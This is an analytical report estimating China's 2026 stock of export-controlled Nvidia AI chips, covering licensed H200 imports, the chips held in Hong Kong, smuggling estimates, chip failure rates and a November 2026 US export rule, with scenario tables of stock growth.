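| Delivered to ByteDance and Tencent | August 2026 | about 20,000 |
| In mainland China, by Grunewald's estimate | November 2026 | about 40,000 |

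In mid-July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips. By November, several major internet companies had about that many each, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Four companies with 10,000 each would account for all of Grunewald's 40,000.

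The smuggling estimate based on 2026 trade records could include some of these legal imports, but the overlap would be small. At the $27,000 per chip that Nvidia reportedly offered Chinese buyers, 40,000 H200s are worth about $1.1 billion, a tenth of the $11 billion of shipments that SemiAnalysis attributed mostly to AI servers bound for China.

### What Nvidia's revenue implies

Nvidia's accounts point to a larger number of licensed chips. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter to late October:

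$2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 ≈ 89,000 chips

In the previous quarter, H200 sales to China were less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's $89 billion in data centre revenue, according to iFeng's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). That is less than $890 million, or at most 33,000 chips. Nvidia shipped no Hopper chips to China in the quarter before that. The total is therefore between 89,000 and 122,000 chips, two to three times Grunewald's estimate.

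Grunewald published the estimate six days before Nvidia announced the $2.4 billion, so it may be too low. The two numbers also measure different things. Nvidia's figure covers sales, and some of the chips sold may have stayed in Hong Kong. The Financial Times reported that Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their allowances off the mainland. The revenue may also include networking equipment or complete servers, in which case it represents fewer chips. At $35,000 per chip, for example, $2.4 billion would buy only about 69,000.

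A mainland total of 40,000 to 90,000 seems reasonable. A total far above 120,000 would be hard to reach without assuming a much lower price or many smuggled H200s, which belong in the smuggling estimates.

Few more licensed H200s are likely to arrive soon. On 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) attributes the change to more cautious management after Jensen Huang's departure that month. Nvidia was also giving up fewer sales than the US had approved, because Beijing had already been refusing most deliveries.

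### The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

Reuters attributed its figure of about 600,000 H200s to two people familiar with the matter. In August, the Financial Times had reported that Nvidia was holding around 500,000, built largely for Chinese customers. The two figures probably cover mostly the same chips, so adding them would double-count.

It is unclear how so many chips got to Hong Kong. If Kessler was right in July that very few had reached the mainland or Hong Kong, nearly all of the 600,000 must have arrived in the next four months. At $27,000 each, they would be worth about $16 billion, but Nvidia had recorded no more than $3.3 billion in licensed Hopper sales to China. Nvidia can move its own inventory without recording a sale, so the simplest explanation is that it still owned most of the chips.

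The numbers fit that explanation fairly well. If Nvidia sold up to 122,000 chips and 40,000 of those went to the mainland, Chinese buyers owned at most 82,000 in Hong Kong. The other 518,000 or more would still belong to Nvidia, a figure close to the half a million in the Financial Times report. Server makers could own some of them instead, if Nvidia recorded those sales under another country.

Whether the Hong Kong chips belong in "China's chips" depends on the definition.

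| What is counted | H200s in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chips in mainland China | about 40,000 |
| Chips in mainland China or Hong Kong | about 640,000 |
| Licensed chips sold to Chinese buyers, wherever they are | about 89,000 to 122,000 |
| Chips running in mainland China | at most about 40,000 |

US export rules treat Hong Kong much like the mainland, and Caixin notes that the 2025 licence requirement for the H20 covered both. Washington therefore regards a chip in a Hong Kong warehouse as already exported to China. The controlled stock covers only the mainland, so it excludes these chips. Excluding them is also more useful here, because the companies that want them still need Beijing's approval to get them.

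A count by ownership, such as Epoch AI's, would include the chips that Chinese companies have paid for and leave out Nvidia's inventory. The difference has mattered more since November. A Chinese company that owns H200s in Hong Kong needs only Beijing's permission to bring them into mainland China, while Nvidia can send its unsold chips to customers in other countries.

Very few of the chips could run in Hong Kong. An eight-chip H200 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 600,000 chips would need roughly 765 megawatts before cooling, more than four times the operating capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus. The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips* reports that Hong Kong doesn't have the electricity for them. Whether chips are ready to use would be a poor test for counting them in the overall stock, though, since the mainland total also includes chips in warehouses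 and unfinished data centres.

If Beijing did let all of them in, they would add 600,000 H100e, about 30 per cent more than all legal purchases through 2025 combined. But memory speed often matters more than computing power for running models, and an H200's memory is only 20 per cent faster than an H20's. China bought 1.5 million H20s, which together have twice the memory bandwidth of the Hong Kong stock.

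### Why Beijing holds the chips back

The Chinese government is reluctant to increase the country's dependence on American technology, according to Reuters. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry. Beijing reportedly offered to let companies buy H200s for training but wanted them to use Chinese processors for inference as much as possible, which fits both explanations.

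Chinese chips are weakest at training. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) calculates that the H200 has about 32 per cent more processing power than Huawei's Ascend 910C and 50 per cent more memory bandwidth. Huawei's software problems also matter more in a training run that links thousands of chips for months.

IFP argued in the same article that American chips would add to China's computing power without replacing domestic ones, because a shortage of parts already kept Chinese production below demand. If so, Beijing is giving up computing power now and getting few extra Chinese chips in return. It may still consider this worthwhile, because companies that can't get enough Nvidia chips have to make their software work on Huawei's, which will make it easier for them to buy more Huawei chips later.

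IFP also expected Chinese companies to buy large numbers of H200s if Washington allowed it, noting that Beijing had not restricted the chip. The companies did want the chips, but IFP did not foresee that Beijing would block most of the purchases. Beijing's policy can change, however. The August deliveries followed pressure from ByteDance, according to The Jerusalem Post.

### Prices inside China

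By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were offering an eight-chip H200 server for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. That is roughly $900,000, or $112,000 per chip, compared with the $27,000 that Nvidia reportedly charged licensed buyers.

The figure is an asking price from one person who spoke to Reuters. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* describes a university's purchase of two H200 cards that same month for 437,350 yuan each, or about $66,000. A complete server also includes processors, memory and networking, but these probably explain only part of the price difference. The university still paid more than twice the licensed price.

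Some of the increase reflects a worldwide shortage. IFP found that the typical cost of renting an H200 rose 25 per cent, from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to $4.00 a year later, although chips normally get cheaper as they age. The tripling in China is far larger, so most of it is probably due to the restrictions and growing Chinese demand.

Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan, or about $3 million. In mid-2025, the Financial Times reported a black-market price of $489,000 for eight B200s. If the newer servers also have eight chips, the price has risen about sixfold. Smuggling may not have fallen, since prices also rise when supply grows more slowly than demand.

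The high prices give owners of H200s in Hong Kong a strong reason to move them to the mainland without Beijing's permission. At the server price, a thousand chips bought for $27 million would sell there for over $100 million. Three people told Reuters that small quantities had already entered through intermediaries and indirect routes. Such chips are hard to classify because they may have left the United States with a valid licence but entered the mainland without approval. An estimate of the stock should count them only once, either as licensed imports or as smuggled chips.

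### The order for three million RTX Pro 5500s

Chinese companies have also ordered Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that needs no US licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of them at about $11,400 each, according to a Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Orders from all Chinese customers came to more than 6 million.

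The RTX Pro 5500 is designed for workstations, the powerful desktop computers that engineers and film studios use. US rules control data centre chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if they are dense enough, but workstation chips need a licence only at 4,800 or more. Nvidia can therefore sell Chinese customers a workstation card with up to twice the arithmetic performance of the H20 without a licence. According to HardverFokusz's *Milliárdos Nvidia-rendelés Kínából* (2026), the card has 84 gigabytes of GDDR7, a graphics memory slower than HBM.

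None of the cards had arrived when Reuters reported the orders in October. Kwon (2026) reports in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* that Nvidia planned to supply the first samples in December 2026 and begin commercial shipments in the first quarter of 2027. One buyer, Shenzhen-listed Tansun Technology, has publicly disclosed that it would buy 20,000 cards but warned that shortages or foreign restrictions could delay or reduce the delivery.

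Most of the orders will go unfilled for a long time. Nvidia reportedly expects to make no more than 3 million of the cards for the whole world in 2027, and it told partners they might get only 5 to 10 per cent of what they requested. For the three large companies, that would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* forecasts even fewer, with only tens of thousands reaching China by early 2027, or about 1 per cent of the 6 million. The two forecasts may be compatible, since the lower one covers only the first four months. Buyers who expect a shortage also tend to order more than they need, so the 6 million figure probably overstates demand.

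The RTX Pro 5500 doesn't need an export licence, so a count of controlled chips excludes it even after it arrives in China. BIS could start requiring one, as it did for the H20 in April 2025. If it did, every card already in China would immediately count towards the stock.

A chip with a TPP below 4,800 is worth at most 0.30 H100e, so 300,000 to 3 million cards would provide at most 90,000 to 900,000 H100e. Chinese companies have already bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in a year for AI work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*. If all of them complied with the export rules, a million cards would provide at most 300,000 H100e that estimates of the controlled stock don't include. Such purchases may also explain much of IDC's high count of Nvidia cards shipped to China in 2025.

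## How fast the stock could grow each year

Public trade records suggest that China's stock of controlled foreign AI chips grew by roughly 35 to 65 per cent in 2026, mostly through smuggling. The stock began the year at about 1.13 million H100e, counting legal purchases and Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips. Growth may have been faster, because the records leave out some smuggling routes.

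Growth could be much lower or higher in other years. If smuggling fell back to its 2024 level and no licensed chips arrived, the stock would grow by 14 per cent in a year. If smuggling reached the top of Epoch AI's range for 2025 and Beijing also let in the 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong, the stock would grow by 168 per cent. Past forecasts are little help in judging which outcome is more likely. Researchers in 2023 predicted far too little smuggling, and a forecast from early 2026 was far too high for legal imports.

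### The forecasts of 2023

*AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) estimated that smugglers could bring 5,500 leading AI chips into China in 2025, with a 95% interval of 150 to 200,000. Epoch AI's median for that year is now 280,000, about 50 times as many, and ChinaTalk's is 216,000. Both are above the 2023 interval.

The forecast made two assumptions, and both make its error look worse. The first was that people linked to China would try to smuggle on a large scale, so 5,500 was the estimate for a serious effort. The second was that governments would add no new measures against smuggling, but Malaysia has since introduced its own permit for high-performance American chips, which should have made smuggling harder.

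Grunewald and Aird considered two ways of smuggling in bulk:

| Method | Chips in 2025 | 95% interval | Loss of computing power per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many shell companies place small orders with distributors | 1,500 | 10–190,000 | 20% |
| A few cloud companies act as fronts and buy in bulk | 14,000 | 900–210,000 | 3% |

Their overall forecast was lower than the cloud-company figure, partly because they suspected that large-scale smuggling was harder than it looked. That suspicion was reasonable, but it moved the forecast further from the later estimates. The charges against Supermicro employees alone involve about 80,000 chips, nearly six times the figure for all cloud-company fronts.

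The last column may help explain the error. A 3 per cent loss means a smuggler buying through a cloud company could break even by charging about 3 per cent more than the normal price. Epoch AI reports that resale prices in China can be 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charges. Smuggling at those prices would be very profitable, so people had a strong reason to do more of it. Grunewald and Aird did warn that sellers might charge far more than they needed to break even.

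Their forecast of world chip production seems to have been at least reasonable. They calculated that 200,000 chips would be about 4 per cent of world production in 2025, which implies a total of about 5 million, and Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. The larger error was in the share of chips that smugglers could divert.

CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) forecast that thousands to tens of thousands of chips would be smuggled each year, though its simulations ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands. The later estimates fall within the simulated range, but a range that wide would have been of little use for planning.

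Both forecasts were more accurate about the causes of smuggling than about its size. Grunewald and Aird expected more smuggling when fewer chips were legally available in China, and the black market grew after the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025. They also expected demand to rise as the gap widened between the chips China could buy legally and the best ones sold elsewhere.

### The forecast for 2026

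In early 2026, Grunewald forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents that year, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. At 2.5 H100e each, that is 800,000 H100e, with an interval of 375,000 to 1.5 million. The forecast covered Chinese-made chips as well as foreign ones, but not chips rented abroad.

| Source of chips | Share of forecast | Forecast | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
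| Licensed H200s | 60% | 480,000 H100e | 40,000 to 90,000 in mainland China |
| Huawei Ascends made in China | 25% | 200,000 H100e | Outside the controlled stock |
| Smuggled chips, and Ascends illegally made abroad | 15% | 120,000 H100e | 375,000 to 625,000 H100e smuggled |

The forecast included 480,000 H200s, but by Grunewald's own estimate in November, only about 40,000 had reached the mainland. Using the lower figure and leaving the rest of the forecast unchanged reduces the total to 360,000 H100e, just below the bottom of the interval.

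The 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval would have more than met the forecast. The forecast was therefore about right on Nvidia's supply but too high on how many chips the Chinese government would accept.

The smuggling forecast was probably too low. The last figure in the table comes from the $11 billion of shipments that Nanos and colleagues found in 2026 trade records, which would pay for about 150,000 to 250,000 chips. The figure is based on the assumptions that nearly all of these chips reached China and that all were Blackwells, which would make smuggling at least three times the forecast.

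For foreign chips, the two errors roughly cancel out. The forecast allowed for up to 600,000 H100e of licensed and smuggled chips combined, and later evidence suggests 415,000 to 715,000. The errors may be related, since companies that couldn't import H200s had more reason to buy on the black market.

### What a yearly figure depends on

The stock's yearly growth depends on which chips are smuggled as well as how many. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 works out to about 1.7 H100e per smuggled chip, up from 0.9 in 2024, because roughly half of the 2025 chips were Blackwells. The same 280,000 chips would add 280,000 H100e if all were from the older Hopper generation, or 700,000 if all were Blackwells.

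Legal imports need approval from both the US and Chinese governments, so the stricter one sets the limit. In 2026, that was the Chinese government. Nvidia also has to be willing to ship the chips. Every 100,000 H200s imported this way would add about 9 per cent to the stock.

Enforcement reduces smuggling, but nobody knows by how much. Epoch AI suggests that fewer chips may have been diverted after authorities broke up several large operations. But prosecutions can make smuggling appear to grow, because each new case reveals shipments from earlier years.

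Random inspections would give a better measure. CNAS proposed that BIS keep a register of exported chips and ask the owners of a random sample to prove that they still have them. The number of inspections needed to find at least one missing chip is:

inspections = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − share of chips missing)

If 10,000 chips were missing out of a million, 229 inspections would give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. Fewer are needed as the smuggled share grows. If 280,000 were missing out of, say, 10 million, about 80 inspections would give the same chance. A few thousand inspections a year, which CNAS expected to cost about $12 million, could replace much of the guesswork about how many smuggled chips go undetected.

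### How quickly chips wear out

Most estimates of China's stock don't account for chips that are retired, and good data on retirements are scarce. In 2023, CNAS found no public failure rates for controlled AI chips in heavy use, so it estimated one from the manufacturer's specification and the failure record of an older supercomputer.

Manufacturers state reliability as the average time between failures. If that average is M years and failures occur at a steady rate, the share of chips that fail in a year is:

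annual failure rate = 1 − e^(−1/M)

| Chip | Average time between failures | Annual failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla K20, by specification | 16 years | 6% |
| Tesla K20, in the Titan supercomputer | about 3 years | 28% |
| A100, by specification | 108 years | 0.9% |
| A100 in heavy use, CNAS's estimate | about 20 years | about 5% |

CNAS assumed that A100s would fail about five times as often as their specification implied, as Titan's K20 chips had. It gives the K20's specified annual failure rate as 3.9 per cent, but the formula gives 6 per cent for an average time to failure of 16 years. The error doesn't affect the A100 estimate, which is based on the times to failure.

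That assumption is weak because it applies data from one machine to a chip from a much later generation. Still, 5 per cent is plausible, since it is about twice the 2.5 per cent that CNAS cites for consumer graphics cards, which usually run for only part of the day.

Engineers can repair some failed chips, and Nvidia can replace those it supports. Smuggled chips have no such support, so a larger share of those that fail are probably retired.

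Owners also scrap working chips when newer ones do the same work more cheaply. This is probably less common in China than elsewhere, because few owners would throw away a working A100 at the prices Chinese buyers were paying in late 2026.

All the A100s that China bought legally provide 62,000 H100e, or 5.5 per cent of the controlled stock. An annual retirement rate of 5 per cent would be like losing nearly all of them each year. A rate of 10 per cent would be like losing all the A100s and A800s, plus a few thousand H800s.

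Retirements would also lower the starting figure. If 5 per cent of chips had failed permanently each year since China bought them, about 45,000 of the 463,000 H100e in legal purchases would have been lost by the end of 2025. The error from ignoring these losses is smaller than the uncertainty about smuggling, but it grows every year.

### Three illustrations

The following cases illustrate how the assumptions combine. They are not forecasts and have no probabilities attached. Each case adds one year of imports to the stock at the end of 2025, which was 1,126,000 H100e before rounding.

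- In the low case, smuggling returns to Epoch AI's median for 2024 and no licensed chips arrive.
- In the middle case, smuggling stays at the 2025 median and 40,000 licensed H200s arrive.
- In the high case, smuggling is at the upper end of Epoch AI's interval for 2025, and Beijing lets in the 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong.

| Case | Smuggled (H100e) | Licensed (H100e) | Stock a year later, no retirements | Growth, no retirements | Growth, 5% retired | Growth, 10% retired |
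|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 159,000 | 0 | 1.29 million | 14% | 9% | 4% |
| Middle | 480,000 | 40,000 | 1.65 million | 46% | 41% | 36% |
| High | 1,289,000 | 600,000 | 3.02 million | 168% | 163% | 158% |

Retirements matter most in the low case, where retiring 10 per cent of the stock each year would offset more than two-thirds of the additions. At 14 per cent, the stock would stop growing. It would shrink if modern chips failed as often as Titan's did and nobody repaired them.

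The high case uses 1,289,000 H100e, the upper estimate of what smugglers brought in during 2025. If they did bring in that much, the stock at the end of the year was already about 1.9 million H100e rather than 1.13 million. Another year like it, plus the Hong Kong chips, would then raise the stock by 99 per cent. The stock would grow by 168 per cent only if smuggling was near the median estimate in 2025 and then rose 2.7-fold. That isn't impossible, since Epoch AI's medians tripled between 2024 and 2025.

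The middle case seems closest to what happened in 2026. The $11 billion in trade records and the licensed H200s together imply growth of 37 to 63 per cent. On the lower reading, SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts equals 750,000 chips, which is 284,000 more than Epoch AI's median for the end of 2025. If the extra chips were all Blackwells that arrived in 2026, the stock grew by a similar amount, about 67 per cent.

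Both figures come from the same firm, and both could be too low. Nanos and colleagues believe that re-export from the United States is the largest source of smuggled chips. If they are right, and the $11 billion includes little of this re-export, total smuggling could be more than twice that amount.

Percentage growth also slows if the flow of chips stays constant. Adding 520,000 H100e every year would increase the stock by 46 per cent in the first year, 32 per cent in the second and 24 per cent in the third. To keep the stock growing by 46 per cent a year, China would need to add about 1.1 million H100e in the third year.

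### Which assumption matters most

The amount of smuggling has the largest effect on the growth rate. The table starts from the middle case, which gives growth of 46 per cent without retirements, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Range | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled computing power | 189,000 to 1,289,000 H100e | 20% to 118% |
| H200s released from Hong Kong | none to 600,000 | 46% to 99% |
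| Models among 280,000 smuggled chips | all Hopper to all Blackwell | 28% to 66% |
| Yearly retirements | 10% to none | 36% to 46% |
| Licensed H200s delivered | 40,000 to 90,000 | 46% to 51% |

The smuggling range is Epoch AI's 90% interval for 2025, so it already includes uncertainty about which models were smuggled. The Hong Kong chips have the next largest effect and, unlike smuggled chips, could all be released at once if Beijing allowed it and Nvidia resumed sales.

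Better data on chip failures would improve the estimates only slightly. Better data on smuggling would improve them a great deal.

### The November 2026 rule

A BIS interim final rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and the agency is collecting comments on it until 19 January 2027. Its provisions affect different parts of China's computing power, and only some affect the controlled stock.

#### Chips rented abroad

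BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in other countries to get around chip export limits. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies and treats Hong Kong as part of China.

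The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million at one data centre or across several linked ones. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is equal to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

That is about 300 B200s, or 38 eight-chip servers. If ChinaTalk's median estimate of about a million rented H100e is right, Chinese companies would need about 1,350 separate data centres to keep renting that many without licences.

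A data centre that already provides more than this has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face limits on future exports. The control also applies if a data centre begins serving Chinese customers after its chips arrive, according to Morrison Foerster. The rule has an exception related to commercial recommendation systems, which could matter to a company such as ByteDance.

Rented chips are outside mainland China, so this part of the rule doesn't directly change the stock of export-controlled chips there. It could increase the stock indirectly, because Chinese companies that lose access to chips in Malaysia may pay more for smuggled ones or press Beijing harder to let in the H200s.

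#### Chips shipped to countries used by smugglers

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips exported to or transferred within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt, but exporters must report those sales. BIS cited the risk of diversion as the reason for the licence requirement, according to Morrison Foerster.

This could reduce the number of smuggled chips in the total. Most of the evidence from trade records involves Malaysia, Indonesia or Singapore, and a licence application lets BIS check the buyer before the chips leave. Grunewald and Aird suggested studying such a requirement in 2023, and their list of ten likely smuggling routes included four of the five countries.

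Smugglers still have other options. India isn't one of the five countries, although it was also on that list and C4ADS has found shipments of restricted chips that went through it. The new requirement also doesn't cover chips that smugglers buy inside the United States, which were already illegal to export to China without a licence.

#### Chinese-made chips and older rules

Another part of the rule makes it harder for chip factories and packaging firms to treat a customer's design as exempt from the controls. It targets cases like Huawei's orders from TSMC through Sophgo. It may reduce the supply of chips designed in China, which are not counted in the controlled stock.

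The rule also formally cancels the AI diffusion rule of January 2025. That should have little effect on the estimates, because BIS had announced the cancellation in May 2025.

### The halt in server shipments

A week after the rule took effect, Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping servers containing its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report cited in the Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Dell and Supermicro told customers there that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. It was unclear whether the halt would last only until the companies worked out how to comply with the rule.

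Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on 23 November, three days before the report. Caixin had linked the company's caution about China to Huang's departure, but that caution evidently continued after he returned.

The halt cuts off new supplies to the four countries that smugglers have used most visibly. In the middle case, smugglers bring in about 40,000 H100e a month. Even if all of these chips came through those countries, a one-month halt would reduce the year's growth by less than 4 percentage points. A lasting halt that halved smuggling would reduce the year's growth from 46 per cent to 25 per cent.

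The effect could take time to appear, because the halt doesn't remove servers already in Southeast Asia. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have suspended loans for related projects. An operator in Malaysia now needs a licence to sell to most local buyers, while buyers in China are paying several times the normal price. Some of the operators' chips could end up on the black market, so smuggling might rise for a few months before it falls.

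### Pending bills

Nanos and colleagues also point to two bills in Congress, RASA and MATCH. RASA, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS clear legal authority over the remote use of controlled chips. It would therefore affect rented computing power, as the November rule does, and make that part of the rule harder to challenge in court.

MATCH is meant to bring allied countries' restrictions on chipmaking equipment into line with American ones. It would mainly affect how many chips China can manufacture. Neither bill would directly change the number of foreign chips that enter China each year, though both could make Chinese companies more eager to get them.

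### Growth compared with the rest of the world

China's stock can grow quickly while its share of the world's computing power falls. Li calculated for Epoch AI that the 8-bit computing power of AI chips sold worldwide grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the world's total computing power grows at the same rate, it will rise from about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 to about 52 million at the end of 2026.

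| Case | Controlled stock a year later | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of 2025 | 1.13 million H100e | 5.6% |
| Low | 1.29 million H100e | 2.5% |
| Middle | 1.65 million H100e | 3.2% |
| High | 3.02 million H100e | 5.8% |

To keep its share of the world total, the stock would have to grow by 160 per cent in one year. That means adding 1.8 million H100e, more than all the controlled foreign chips China had acquired by the end of 2025. Only the high case adds that many, and only if smuggling in 2025 was near the median. In the middle case, the share would hold steady only if world growth slowed from 160 per cent to 46 per cent.

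China's share of the world total would still fall if Chinese-made chips were included. China had about 2 million H100e of foreign and domestic chips at the end of 2025, or 10 per cent of the world total. Adding the middle case and Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's 2026 output would increase that by nearly 70 per cent, to 3.4 million, but the share would fall to less than 7 per cent.
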